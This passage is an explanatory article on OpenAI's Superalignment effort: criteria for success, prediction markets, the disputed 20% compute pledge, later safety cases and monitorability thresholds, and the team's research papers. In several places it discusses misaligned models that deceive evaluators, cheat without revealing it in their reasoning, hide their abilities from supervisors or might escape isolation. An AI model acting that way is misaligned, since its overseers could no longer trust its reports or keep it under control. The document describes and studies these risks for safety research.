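A user of Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, listed such results for the question *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*. One was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it so that it makes a chosen mistake, such as carrying a digit two places instead of one. Another was detecting deceptive alignment in a language model and identifying when it develops during training. The last item was anything else the user would recognise as a breakthrough on seeing it. The user admitted that the rules were subjective and promised not to bet.

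Anyone could check whether the edited model made the chosen addition mistake, but making that mistake would be far from enough to show that a superintelligence would do what people intend.

These arguments explain why OpenAI did not set a score, but not why it did not set a procedure for judging success. In 2023 it could have named a panel of outside reviewers, promised them access to its methods and models, and asked them to publish a verdict in July 2027. The panel could have chosen its own tests as the research developed, so no one would have needed to know in advance which methods would work.

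### Possible endpoints

The team already planned to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI could have made this test one criterion for success by setting thresholds, for example that the methods must catch 95% of misaligned models while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of aligned ones.

Suppose developers then use those methods on 100 new models, 20 of which are misaligned. The methods catch 19 of the 20 and pass 76 of the 80 aligned models, so 77 models pass and one of them is misaligned. But the 95% detection rate came from models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. If the methods catch only half of the models that became misaligned by accident, 10 of those pass along with the 76 aligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 12% chance of being misaligned, instead of 1.3%. Both cases would meet the endpoint, and no one could tell from the published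 detection rate which was true.

A test also becomes less reliable if developers keep changing their training in response to its results. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Leike argued that if the interpretability team judges only one model a week and says only pass or fail, it reveals at most one bit of information a week. He also pointed to ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which was still useful even though researchers had measurably distorted its scores by using them to choose models for years.

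Leike's limit helps, but the information that still leaks out adds up. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one training method from a million. Misaligned models may also try to mislead their evaluators, which isn't a problem with ImageNet's images. Detecting misaligned models would be a more trustworthy measure of success if outsiders created the models and held some back for a final test.

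A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem of testing only a sample. Leike told Filan that for superintelligence he wanted much more confidence than a set of experiments could give, which was part of the appeal of formal verification. But a proof is useful only if its specification is right. Filan said he had no compact description of how he wanted a superintelligent AI to behave, and that if people had one, there would be no alignment problem. Leike replied that a capable model would understand what people want from everything they had written, so the challenge was to make it act on that understanding. This may be right, but it doesn't provide a specification to use in a proof. Leike also said theoretical results often rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

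The announcement didn't say who would judge whether the team had succeeded. An independent auditor could do so without the incentive to report good news, but would still have to decide what to accept as proof. The auditor would probably have to use the kinds of tools the team was developing, such as interpretability and scalable oversight. If those tools can't detect a certain kind of deception, an honest auditor who uses them will miss it too.

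Expert agreement is the closest to OpenAI's own criterion, but the two groups in the "machine learning and safety community" began with different views. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, claimed that almost every alignment researcher he knew outside OpenAI and Anthropic saw obvious flaws in the plan. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that most of the machine learning community didn't think misalignment would be a problem at all. Mowshowitz disputed this with a survey in which 4% of respondents said it was not a real problem, while 58% called it very important or among the most important problems.

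People who never expected a problem will readily believe that someone has solved it, so the result of a vote would depend heavily on who could take part. Experts can also agree and be wrong, especially about a system none of them has seen.

For the automated researcher, the most practical endpoint was probably a detection rate on models that outside auditors had prepared in secret. The auditors could have tested an existing system and published the result. For superintelligence, any test available in advance can provide at most an argument that informed people find convincing. OpenAI was probably right to make that the criterion in its footnote, but it needed to specify whom to ask and how.

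### The odds of success

In July 2023, Leike told Filan that he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money market that put the team's chance of success at 15%. Leike pointed out that people there were betting on success within four years, which could be much harder than success without a deadline.

One person could hold both views. If the plan has an 85% chance of working eventually and a 15% chance of working by July 2027, the chance that it works by then, if it works at all, is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. That would be low for a deadline the team had described as achievable.

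The 15% is also partly a forecast of how the team would judge its own work, not only of whether it would solve the problem. Mowshowitz described a Manifold market with the same odds that was to be settled by the verdict of the team itself, which no longer exists. Anyone who expected the team to fool itself therefore had a reason to bet on success. Mowshowitz bet against success, and described this as largely a bet that the team would be honest with itself. His stake of 25 units of play money lowered the price by a percentage point, so the figure was a rough indication at best.

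Another market, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, had an outside judge. One trader asked whether "core technical challenges" meant the challenges as Yudkowsky saw them or as OpenAI did. The market's creator chose Yudkowsky's view, and the trader replied that the answer might then already be no, because the team was working on something else. The rules also counted the team's dissolution as a failure, and the market closed with a "no" on 20 May 2024. The Manifold market on a significant breakthrough had a similar rule and had closed three days earlier. Both markets closed because the team was dissolved, so their outcomes are little evidence of whether its research would have worked.

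On the day of the announcement, a user called NMorrison (2023) posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The question is still open. Forecasters put the chance at 1% in September 2025 and again in June 2026, by which time 218 people had taken part. The answer depends only on what OpenAI announces, which makes the question easy to settle but means it doesn't measure whether the announcement would be true.

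A related Metaculus question is closer to the footnote's standard because it turns "convince the community" into something a survey could measure. Forecasters predict what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The forecast was 40.6% in September 2025 and 19.8% the following June, but with fewer than 40 forecasters, the fall may not mean much.

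There is also a market on whether OpenAI will admit failure after 2027, as Leike promised it would. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* had a price of 23%. A statement that OpenAI has not solved the problem but expects to in a few more years would count as a "yes". If OpenAI makes no official statement and its leaders publicly disagree, the market will resolve to "no".

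The companion Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence before 2030*, requires OpenAI's leaders to all say they are at least 95% sure that their method will work and that the resulting superintelligence will be safe and aligned. Thinking the method is a good enough bet to try would not count. This standard is clearer than "a very high level of confidence", but it would still let a company claim success while seeing a 5% chance of failure, which Sutskever and Leike thought could include human extinction.

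### Repeated checks in place of one solution

By late 2026 OpenAI had turned to the more limited question of whether a system is safe enough for a stated use, which it could ask many times. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

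Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now writes explicit safety cases before certain reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The Free Press Journal reported that these are the runs OpenAI expects to make its most advanced models significantly more capable. Altman said the industry's older safety frameworks had focused more on the release of finished models than on what happened during development.

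OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August, the month after its AI agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the meantime it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring rules were more exact. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule has a trigger, a time limit and people responsible for the decision, all of which the 2023 goal lacked. It can be this definite because a specific breach is much easier to define than alignment.

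The safety cases are less exact. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. New and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, so experience with one model is a limited guide to the next. The guidelines in which OpenAI used that phrase covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release to the public.

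A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), extended the checks to those stages. A model now needs a safety review before OpenAI's own staff can use it outside research, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This differs substantially from the original goal, because a safety case can succeed by showing that the model cannot escape isolation, even if nobody knows whether it is aligned.

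The audience has changed too. Sutskever and Leike wanted to convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI's reviews may go to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Altman said he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", but that statement does not require outsiders to agree before a model advances.

Repeated checks also share a weakness with the plan to align one generation of models after another, because small chances of error accumulate. If each review independently has a 2% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 reviews is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Checks that seem reliable one at a time may therefore not be reliable enough for a long series of increasingly powerful models.

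In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt a series of capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it went beyond each one. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each actual next word or word fragment)

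A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The measure is precise, but to compare models fairly, developers would need to use the same text and divide it into words or fragments in the same way. Perplexity may also miss skills that a model acquires later, through reinforcement learning. It does not measure alignment either, because a model can predict text extremely well and still deceive its users.

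Perplexity would therefore show when a check was due, but a different measure would be needed to tell whether the model had passed. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposed monitorability, which is how reliably people or other AI systems can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI said that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable, so each threshold may be harder to pass than the last. It did not say how monitorable a model must be, and accepted that interpreting the standards would require some judgement.

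The proposal also changed what alignment was supposed to achieve. In 2023 OpenAI had set out to make superintelligence follow human intent, however much smarter than people it was. Three years later it argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore wanted to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, with limits that could be relaxed as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Under the new proposal, meeting the original goal in full would not have been enough to make superintelligence safe to build at every level of intelligence.

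## What did a fifth of OpenAI's compute mean, and how much arrived?

In the July 2023 announcement, Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" towards aligning superintelligence. They did not say how much compute that was, how much was due each year, or which teams could use it.

Readers interpreted the pledge in different ways. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told newsletter subscribers that the new team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips that OpenAI had not yet ordered. Leike also used shorthand in a post that AIwire quoted: "20% of compute is not a small amount".

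### What "secured to date" covered

Leike told Filan that "compute secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had on order. If it had 60 chips running and 40 on order, a fifth of the total would be 20 chips, or a third of those running. Handing over that many at once would have taken a lot of capacity from OpenAI's other work, so a slow start would have been reasonable. In his Fortune report, Kahn described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's "then-available" resources, which leaves out the orders and would make it 12 chips in this example.

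Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He called it the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and thought it might exceed all the others combined. If the share had been much larger, people could have doubted that OpenAI would provide it, because the company also needed a lot of compute to train its most advanced models.

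Neither reason is an estimate of how much compute the research would take. Leike said the team didn't know and might need much less than the pledge or much more. He said it still had a lot of work to do to learn how to spend the compute wisely. He was fairly optimistic that the team could get more if it found a good use for it.

### How much each reading would provide

The pledge is also ambiguous about time, because "compute" can mean a set of chips or the work those chips do. If OpenAI dedicated a fifth of its chips for four years, the researchers could use them every year, but a fifth of a fixed amount of computing work would be a single total, which OpenAI could provide in instalments of any size.

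One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, that these were all it could use in the first year, and that its capacity then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

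| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "to date" fix the base in July 2023, which rules out the 300 units. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it acquired more compute, Leike said only that it depended on how things went.

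The wording permits each of the other readings. Twenty units every year is probably closest to what people mean when they say a company has dedicated equipment to a project, but the problem's share of OpenAI's capacity would still fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. Under the reading that requires the least compute, OpenAI could meet the pledge by giving the problem about 1.3% of its capacity every year.

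### What the team received

Kahn's report appeared on 21 May 2024, a few days after Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

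OpenAI's researchers could also ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings. According to the same sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

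OpenAI's refusals to give the team more compute are stronger evidence against the company than the small amount the team received. Leike had said that the team might not need all the compute, and if it had few experiments ready, it could have used very little without OpenAI breaking its word. But the team asked for more, and one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

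The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, while one said that it had affected the team from the start. If it began in July, the board crisis can't have caused it. The date matters less for judging the pledge, because all the sources agreed that the team had never come near 20%.

Kahn's sources gave no figure for how much compute the team received. In Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster (a group of linked chips), which had the worst chips. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16* on his blog, thezvi. The newsletter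 Tech Brew summarised the New Yorker's report as 1–2% "on the oldest hardware", but the researcher had said most of the compute was there, not all of it.

If the 1–2% is a share of OpenAI's chips, the team had an even smaller share of its computing power. For example, if a team has two of a company's 100 chips, and each does a third as much work as any of the other 98, the team has 2% of the chips but only about 0.7% of the computing power.

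The New Yorker's percentage is a share of the company's compute while the team existed, whereas the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled from 100 units to 200, 2% of it would be 4 units, or 4% of the original base. That is still far below 20%, but not much less than the 5 units a year the team would get if the smallest total were spread evenly over four years.

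The two reports agree, but they may not be independent. Both rely mainly on unnamed people who worked on the team or knew its work well, and some of the New Yorker's four sources may have been among Kahn's six. Researchers also have a reason to feel short of chips at any company where many teams compete for them. But Leike complained about the shortage under his own name.

According to the New Yorker article, the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI denies. In the passage thezvi reproduces, the denial follows that claim, not the 1–2% figure.

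Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this account of a private conversation is accurate, it is damaging. Leike had defended 20% in July 2023 as a share that OpenAI could realistically provide, and if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, Murati could have told him so.

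The pledge was useful to OpenAI even if little of the compute arrived. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers may therefore have stayed partly because of compute they never received.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July, two months after Kahn's report. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it didn't plan to, what the actual percentage was.

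The senators had restated the pledge in broader terms. Sutskever and Leike had promised a share of the compute secured by July 2023 to superintelligence alignment, which is one part of AI safety. The senators also asked OpenAI for a percentage only if it answered no, so it could answer yes without giving one.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, the company said it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. In his letter, Kwon specified that this meant 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July. He wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to a specific team. In his answer on compute, he did not say how much OpenAI had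 allocated so far.

The original announcement gave Kwon some support. Sutskever and Leike had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and in the next sentence they called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many teams to contribute. Another group at the company could therefore have used part of the 20% to study the problem. The subtitle supports the opposite reading, because the promise of compute "to this effort" comes right after a mention of the new team, and many readers took the phrase to mean the team.

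The original text gives much less support to counting "safety efforts happening across our company" toward the pledge. Sutskever and Leike treated the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work, it could meet the pledge without doing anything new. Suppose, in the example above, that it was already spending 15 units a year on making ChatGPT safe. It would reach the smallest total of 20 units in 16 months without running any experiments on superintelligence.

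Leike's explanation at the time also makes "always intended" hard to accept. He told Filan that OpenAI had made the commitment because one of the team's main bets was to turn compute into progress on alignment, which would take a lot of compute. He described the recipient loosely, as "this effort" and then "the effort of aligning superintelligence", but neither phrase covers the everyday safety of ChatGPT.

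Kwon also replaced Sutskever and Leike's "next four years", which end in July 2027, with "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

### Did OpenAI break the pledge?

If the compute was meant for the team and the anonymous accounts are roughly right, OpenAI broke the pledge. In the example, 1–2% of the first year's capacity for ten months is 0.8 to 1.7 units. Even the smallest total, spread evenly, would have provided about 4.2 units by then. OpenAI can't make up the difference, because the team no longer exists.

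If OpenAI meant the compute for the superalignment problem, it could still deliver it through other teams. Nobody can prove before July 2027 that it won't, because it could provide very little for three years and nearly all of the total in the fourth.

Waiting would also make the pledge easier to keep. If the team had received only its 0.8 to 1.7 units by the start of the fourth year, the 18 or 19 units still due would take less than 2.5% of that year's 800 units.

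Providing most of the compute late could be reasonable, because the plan would need the most once there was an automated researcher to run in large numbers, and there wasn't one in 2023. Leike told Filan that the pledge meant there would be compute for an automated researcher if the team built one.

But the team had to do its own research first, and it wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could make an automated researcher trustworthy. Compute that arrived in the fourth year could have satisfied the pledge's wording, but it would have been too late for those experiments.

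Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, calls the promise "massively broken". If the reports are accurate, that is a fair judgement of what many readers thought OpenAI had promised, but the wording alone is not enough to prove it.

The fault lies in the pledge's wording, which didn't entitle the team to any particular amount in any quarter, even though OpenAI set its budgets quarterly. When the company's leaders refused a request for compute, the team had no guaranteed minimum to cite. A fixed amount for each year would have provided one and let outsiders judge the pledge in July 2024 instead of 2027.

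Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, did not settle how much compute the company's alignment researchers received. Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman of betraying promises to keep the company a nonprofit. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She later accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported.

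To judge the pledge in July 2027, outsiders will need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much it has used since then to work on aligning superintelligence. They will also need a list of the projects it counted, because a total that included routine safety work on ChatGPT could reach 20% even if OpenAI had not kept its original promise.

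## What did the team produce?

At least four research papers name the Superalignment team as their source. OpenAI released one in December 2023 and the other three in June and July 2024, after it had dissolved the team.

The four papers came from different groups within the team. The December paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, credits the Generalization group. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) credits the Interpretability group. It also thanks Leike and Sutskever for leading the team, and a colleague for supporting the work after the two left. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) names the scalable oversight group, and *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) names a "Games" group. The last two papers list Leike as an author and note that he did the work while at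 OpenAI.

| Subject | What the researchers tried | Part of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Training a large model on a small model's flawed answers | Generalizing from work people can judge to work they can't |
| Sparse autoencoders | Splitting GPT-4's internal activity into millions of simpler parts | Interpretability |
| Code critics | Training a model to point out bugs to human reviewers | Scalable oversight |
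| Prover-verifier games | Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check | Scalable oversight |

Some OpenAI research on these subjects is older than the team and was not its own product. The critiques of summaries date from 2022, and the company published its explanations of GPT-2's neurons in May 2023, two months before it announced Superalignment. Six of the nine people who wrote the sparse autoencoder paper had worked on the neuron explanations, so the later research continued the earlier work.

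### A small model teaching a large one

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns and eleven co-authors had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. They could then measure how much the large model gained from a less capable teacher.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels does better than those labels. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but misses sarcasm, so it marks "Bravo, two hours I'll never get back" as positive. A large model trained on those labels might learn to repeat the mistake. But it has probably read a lot of sarcasm already, so it might pick up from the other labels that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion, and then get the sarcastic reviews right too.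 The researchers hoped that a supervisor would only need to bring out what a strong model already knew, not teach it anything new.

They used models built like GPT-4, with training compute that varied by a factor of ten million, and tried three kinds of task:

- Language questions: 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions.
- Chess puzzles: the model had to find the best first move.
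- Reward modelling: the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

Each experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers divided the training examples into two sets and trained the small model on the correct answers to the first set.
2. The small model answered the second set. Its answers, mistakes included, became the weak labels.
3. The researchers trained a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
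4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called its result the strong ceiling.
5. They compared the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on a separate test set.

The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the result is 12/20, or 0.6. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

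The measure does not show how many mistakes remain. The student in this example gets 28% of the questions wrong. If the supervisor had scored 95%, the student 98% and the ceiling 100%, the result would also be 0.6, with only 2% wrong. Researchers also need the correct answers to find the ceiling, and nobody would have those for the superhuman tasks the team cared about. They can therefore use the score to compare methods on today's models, but not to confirm that a method has worked on a superintelligence.

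### Results on the three kinds of task

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. On the language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was many orders of magnitude smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. GPT-4 typically recovered about half when a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 supervised it.

To improve on this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own answers, even when the weak labels disagree. They called it an auxiliary confidence loss:

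loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own firm answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The firm answer is the student's prediction turned into a yes or no. The researchers set the cutoff so that half the answers in each batch are yes, because they had balanced the datasets that way. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

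The effect is the same as training the student towards a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the weak label gives a 30% chance that the answer is yes, while the student's firm answer is yes, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Plain training would have pulled the student towards no. The new target pulls it towards yes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly worsened results for smaller students. It works only if the strong model's own answer is usually right. That is a safe assumption for detecting sarcasm in film reviews, but if a model were confidently wrong about what people wanted, the confidence loss would strengthen its error, and a weak supervisor might not notice.

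The results were weaker on chess, where students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less, which is discouraging because the gap between people and models will keep growing. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models with no chess training beyond what they had learned from ordinary text.

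The researchers also used the chess puzzles to test a small version of the plan's central idea, in which each generation of models helps align the next. They had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This worked better than having the small model supervise the final student directly, especially for the largest students. But in early trials the method helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

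Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was fairly close in size. In the earlier example, where the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, recovering 10% would put the student at 62%. This is the most worrying of the three results, because RLHF depends on its reward model. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

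The researchers found that it helped to train the student first to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without telling it which answers people had preferred, and only then to train it on the weak labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought that share to between 30% and 40%. However, the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which they described as cheating.

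The timing matters because a student gradually picks up its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the training data. Encouragingly, though, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

The paper's appendix covers a different kind of imperfect supervision, in which the labels are correct but exist only for easy problems. This is close to the approach Leike had hoped would work. The researchers trained models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language questions, large models trained on easy examples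 often did well.

### How far the comparison with superintelligence holds

Burns and his co-authors named two important differences between their experiments and the real problem. Both could make the results look too good.

The first is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, since it will have learned from human text. If people train it on their own judgements, it may give the answer a person would give instead of its best answer. GPT-4 had not learned from the output of small models in this way, so it was less likely to learn to copy its supervisor.

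The other difference is that GPT-4's training text probably included simple science questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text in the same way, and might be harder to bring out.

The researchers tested this second worry with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The student built on a network that had been trained on pictures without labels, so it could not have learned the answers beforehand. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test images correctly and the student 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap. But people can easily label these images, so the experiment is still far from a test of superhuman work.

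Another difference that matters for alignment is that none of these student models had an incentive to hide its abilities. The experiments measured whether flawed labels could bring out a model's ability to do a task, and a high score would be much weaker evidence about a model that was trying to mislead its supervisor.

The paper, released five months into the four-year effort, also discusses what would convince the team that it had a "solution" to superalignment, but does not give a complete answer. The team expected a convincing solution to require experiments closer to the real problem, methods that keep working as models grow, and a scientific understanding of when and why those methods work.

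### What later theory adds

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked on the third of those requirements. They proved limits on how far a student can pull ahead of its supervisor. For tasks where a model chooses between categories, the result is:

E_w − C√D ≤ E_s ≤ E_w + C√D

E_w is the supervisor's error, E_s is the student's, D is how much their predictions differ, and C is a positive constant. E_w, E_s and D are all KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.

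Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and C is 1. If D is 0.04, its square root is 0.2, and the student's error must lie between 0.10 and 0.50. If the student copies its supervisor more closely and D falls to 0.01, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.40. A student therefore can't do much better than its supervisor without disagreeing with it, but training on weak labels pushes the student to agree.

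This fits what OpenAI observed. Students that trained for too long on the weak labels lost accuracy, and the confidence loss helped by letting them disagree with those labels. But the upper limit shows that disagreement can also make a student worse, so the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. Yao and colleagues did prove a guaranteed gain for tasks where the model predicts a number, under an assumption about the models' confidence.

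They tested the theory on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small public models, using examples of harmless and harmful answers. Students learned more from more capable supervisors, as the theory predicts. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right less closely. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on the student's own confidence.

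This work identifies limits of the method but doesn't dispute OpenAI's results. The tests used models far smaller than GPT-4, so they don't establish whether the poor results on reward modelling would improve with larger models. Yao and colleagues also considered the theory of weak-to-strong generalization still underdeveloped more than a year after the original paper.

### Looking for concepts inside GPT-4

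Leike had suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain, and Gao and colleagues tried a different unit, the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild the activity inside a language model from a small number of active parts, called latents. Researchers hope each latent will stand for a single concept that people can recognise, even if the model spreads that concept over many neurons.

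The calculation has two steps:

latents = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

rebuilt activity = W_dec × latents + b

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point in a text. The autoencoder learns W_enc, W_dec and b. TopK keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, latent strengths of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.9, 0, 0.6 and 0. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version.

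The team trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In large autoencoders, many latents often stop responding to anything. In the team's tests, up to 90% did so without countermeasures. Only 7% did in the largest autoencoder, where the team used countermeasures, leaving nearly 15 million working.

To measure how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder had captured, the researchers replaced the model's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The reconstruction therefore left out a lot that a safety check based only on the latents could miss. Many latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to several unrelated things.

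The paper also showed a weakness in OpenAI's earlier method of scoring explanations. One feature responded at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that it responded to every "stop" still got a high score. Using GPT-4 to catch such overly broad explanations took an extremely large amount of computing power. Gao and colleagues instead used a program that needed much less computing power but could describe only simple patterns of words, and tested it on GPT-2. They had made more progress in finding features than in getting AI to explain them. They left practical uses, such as detecting unusual behaviour, to future work.

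The team had also released a tool for this kind of research, Transformer Debugger, in March 2024. OpenAI describes it on GitHub as a way to investigate specific behaviours of small language models, using automated interpretability and sparse autoencoders. A researcher can ask why a model chose one word instead of another, then change part of its internal activity and see whether the choice changes. The tool supported the interpretability part of the plan, though it was more a piece of research software than a finding.

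### A model that reviews code

McAleese and colleagues put Leike's idea of planted flaws into practice. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors, who already knew what was wrong with the altered code, then compared several critiques of it. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on faulty code.

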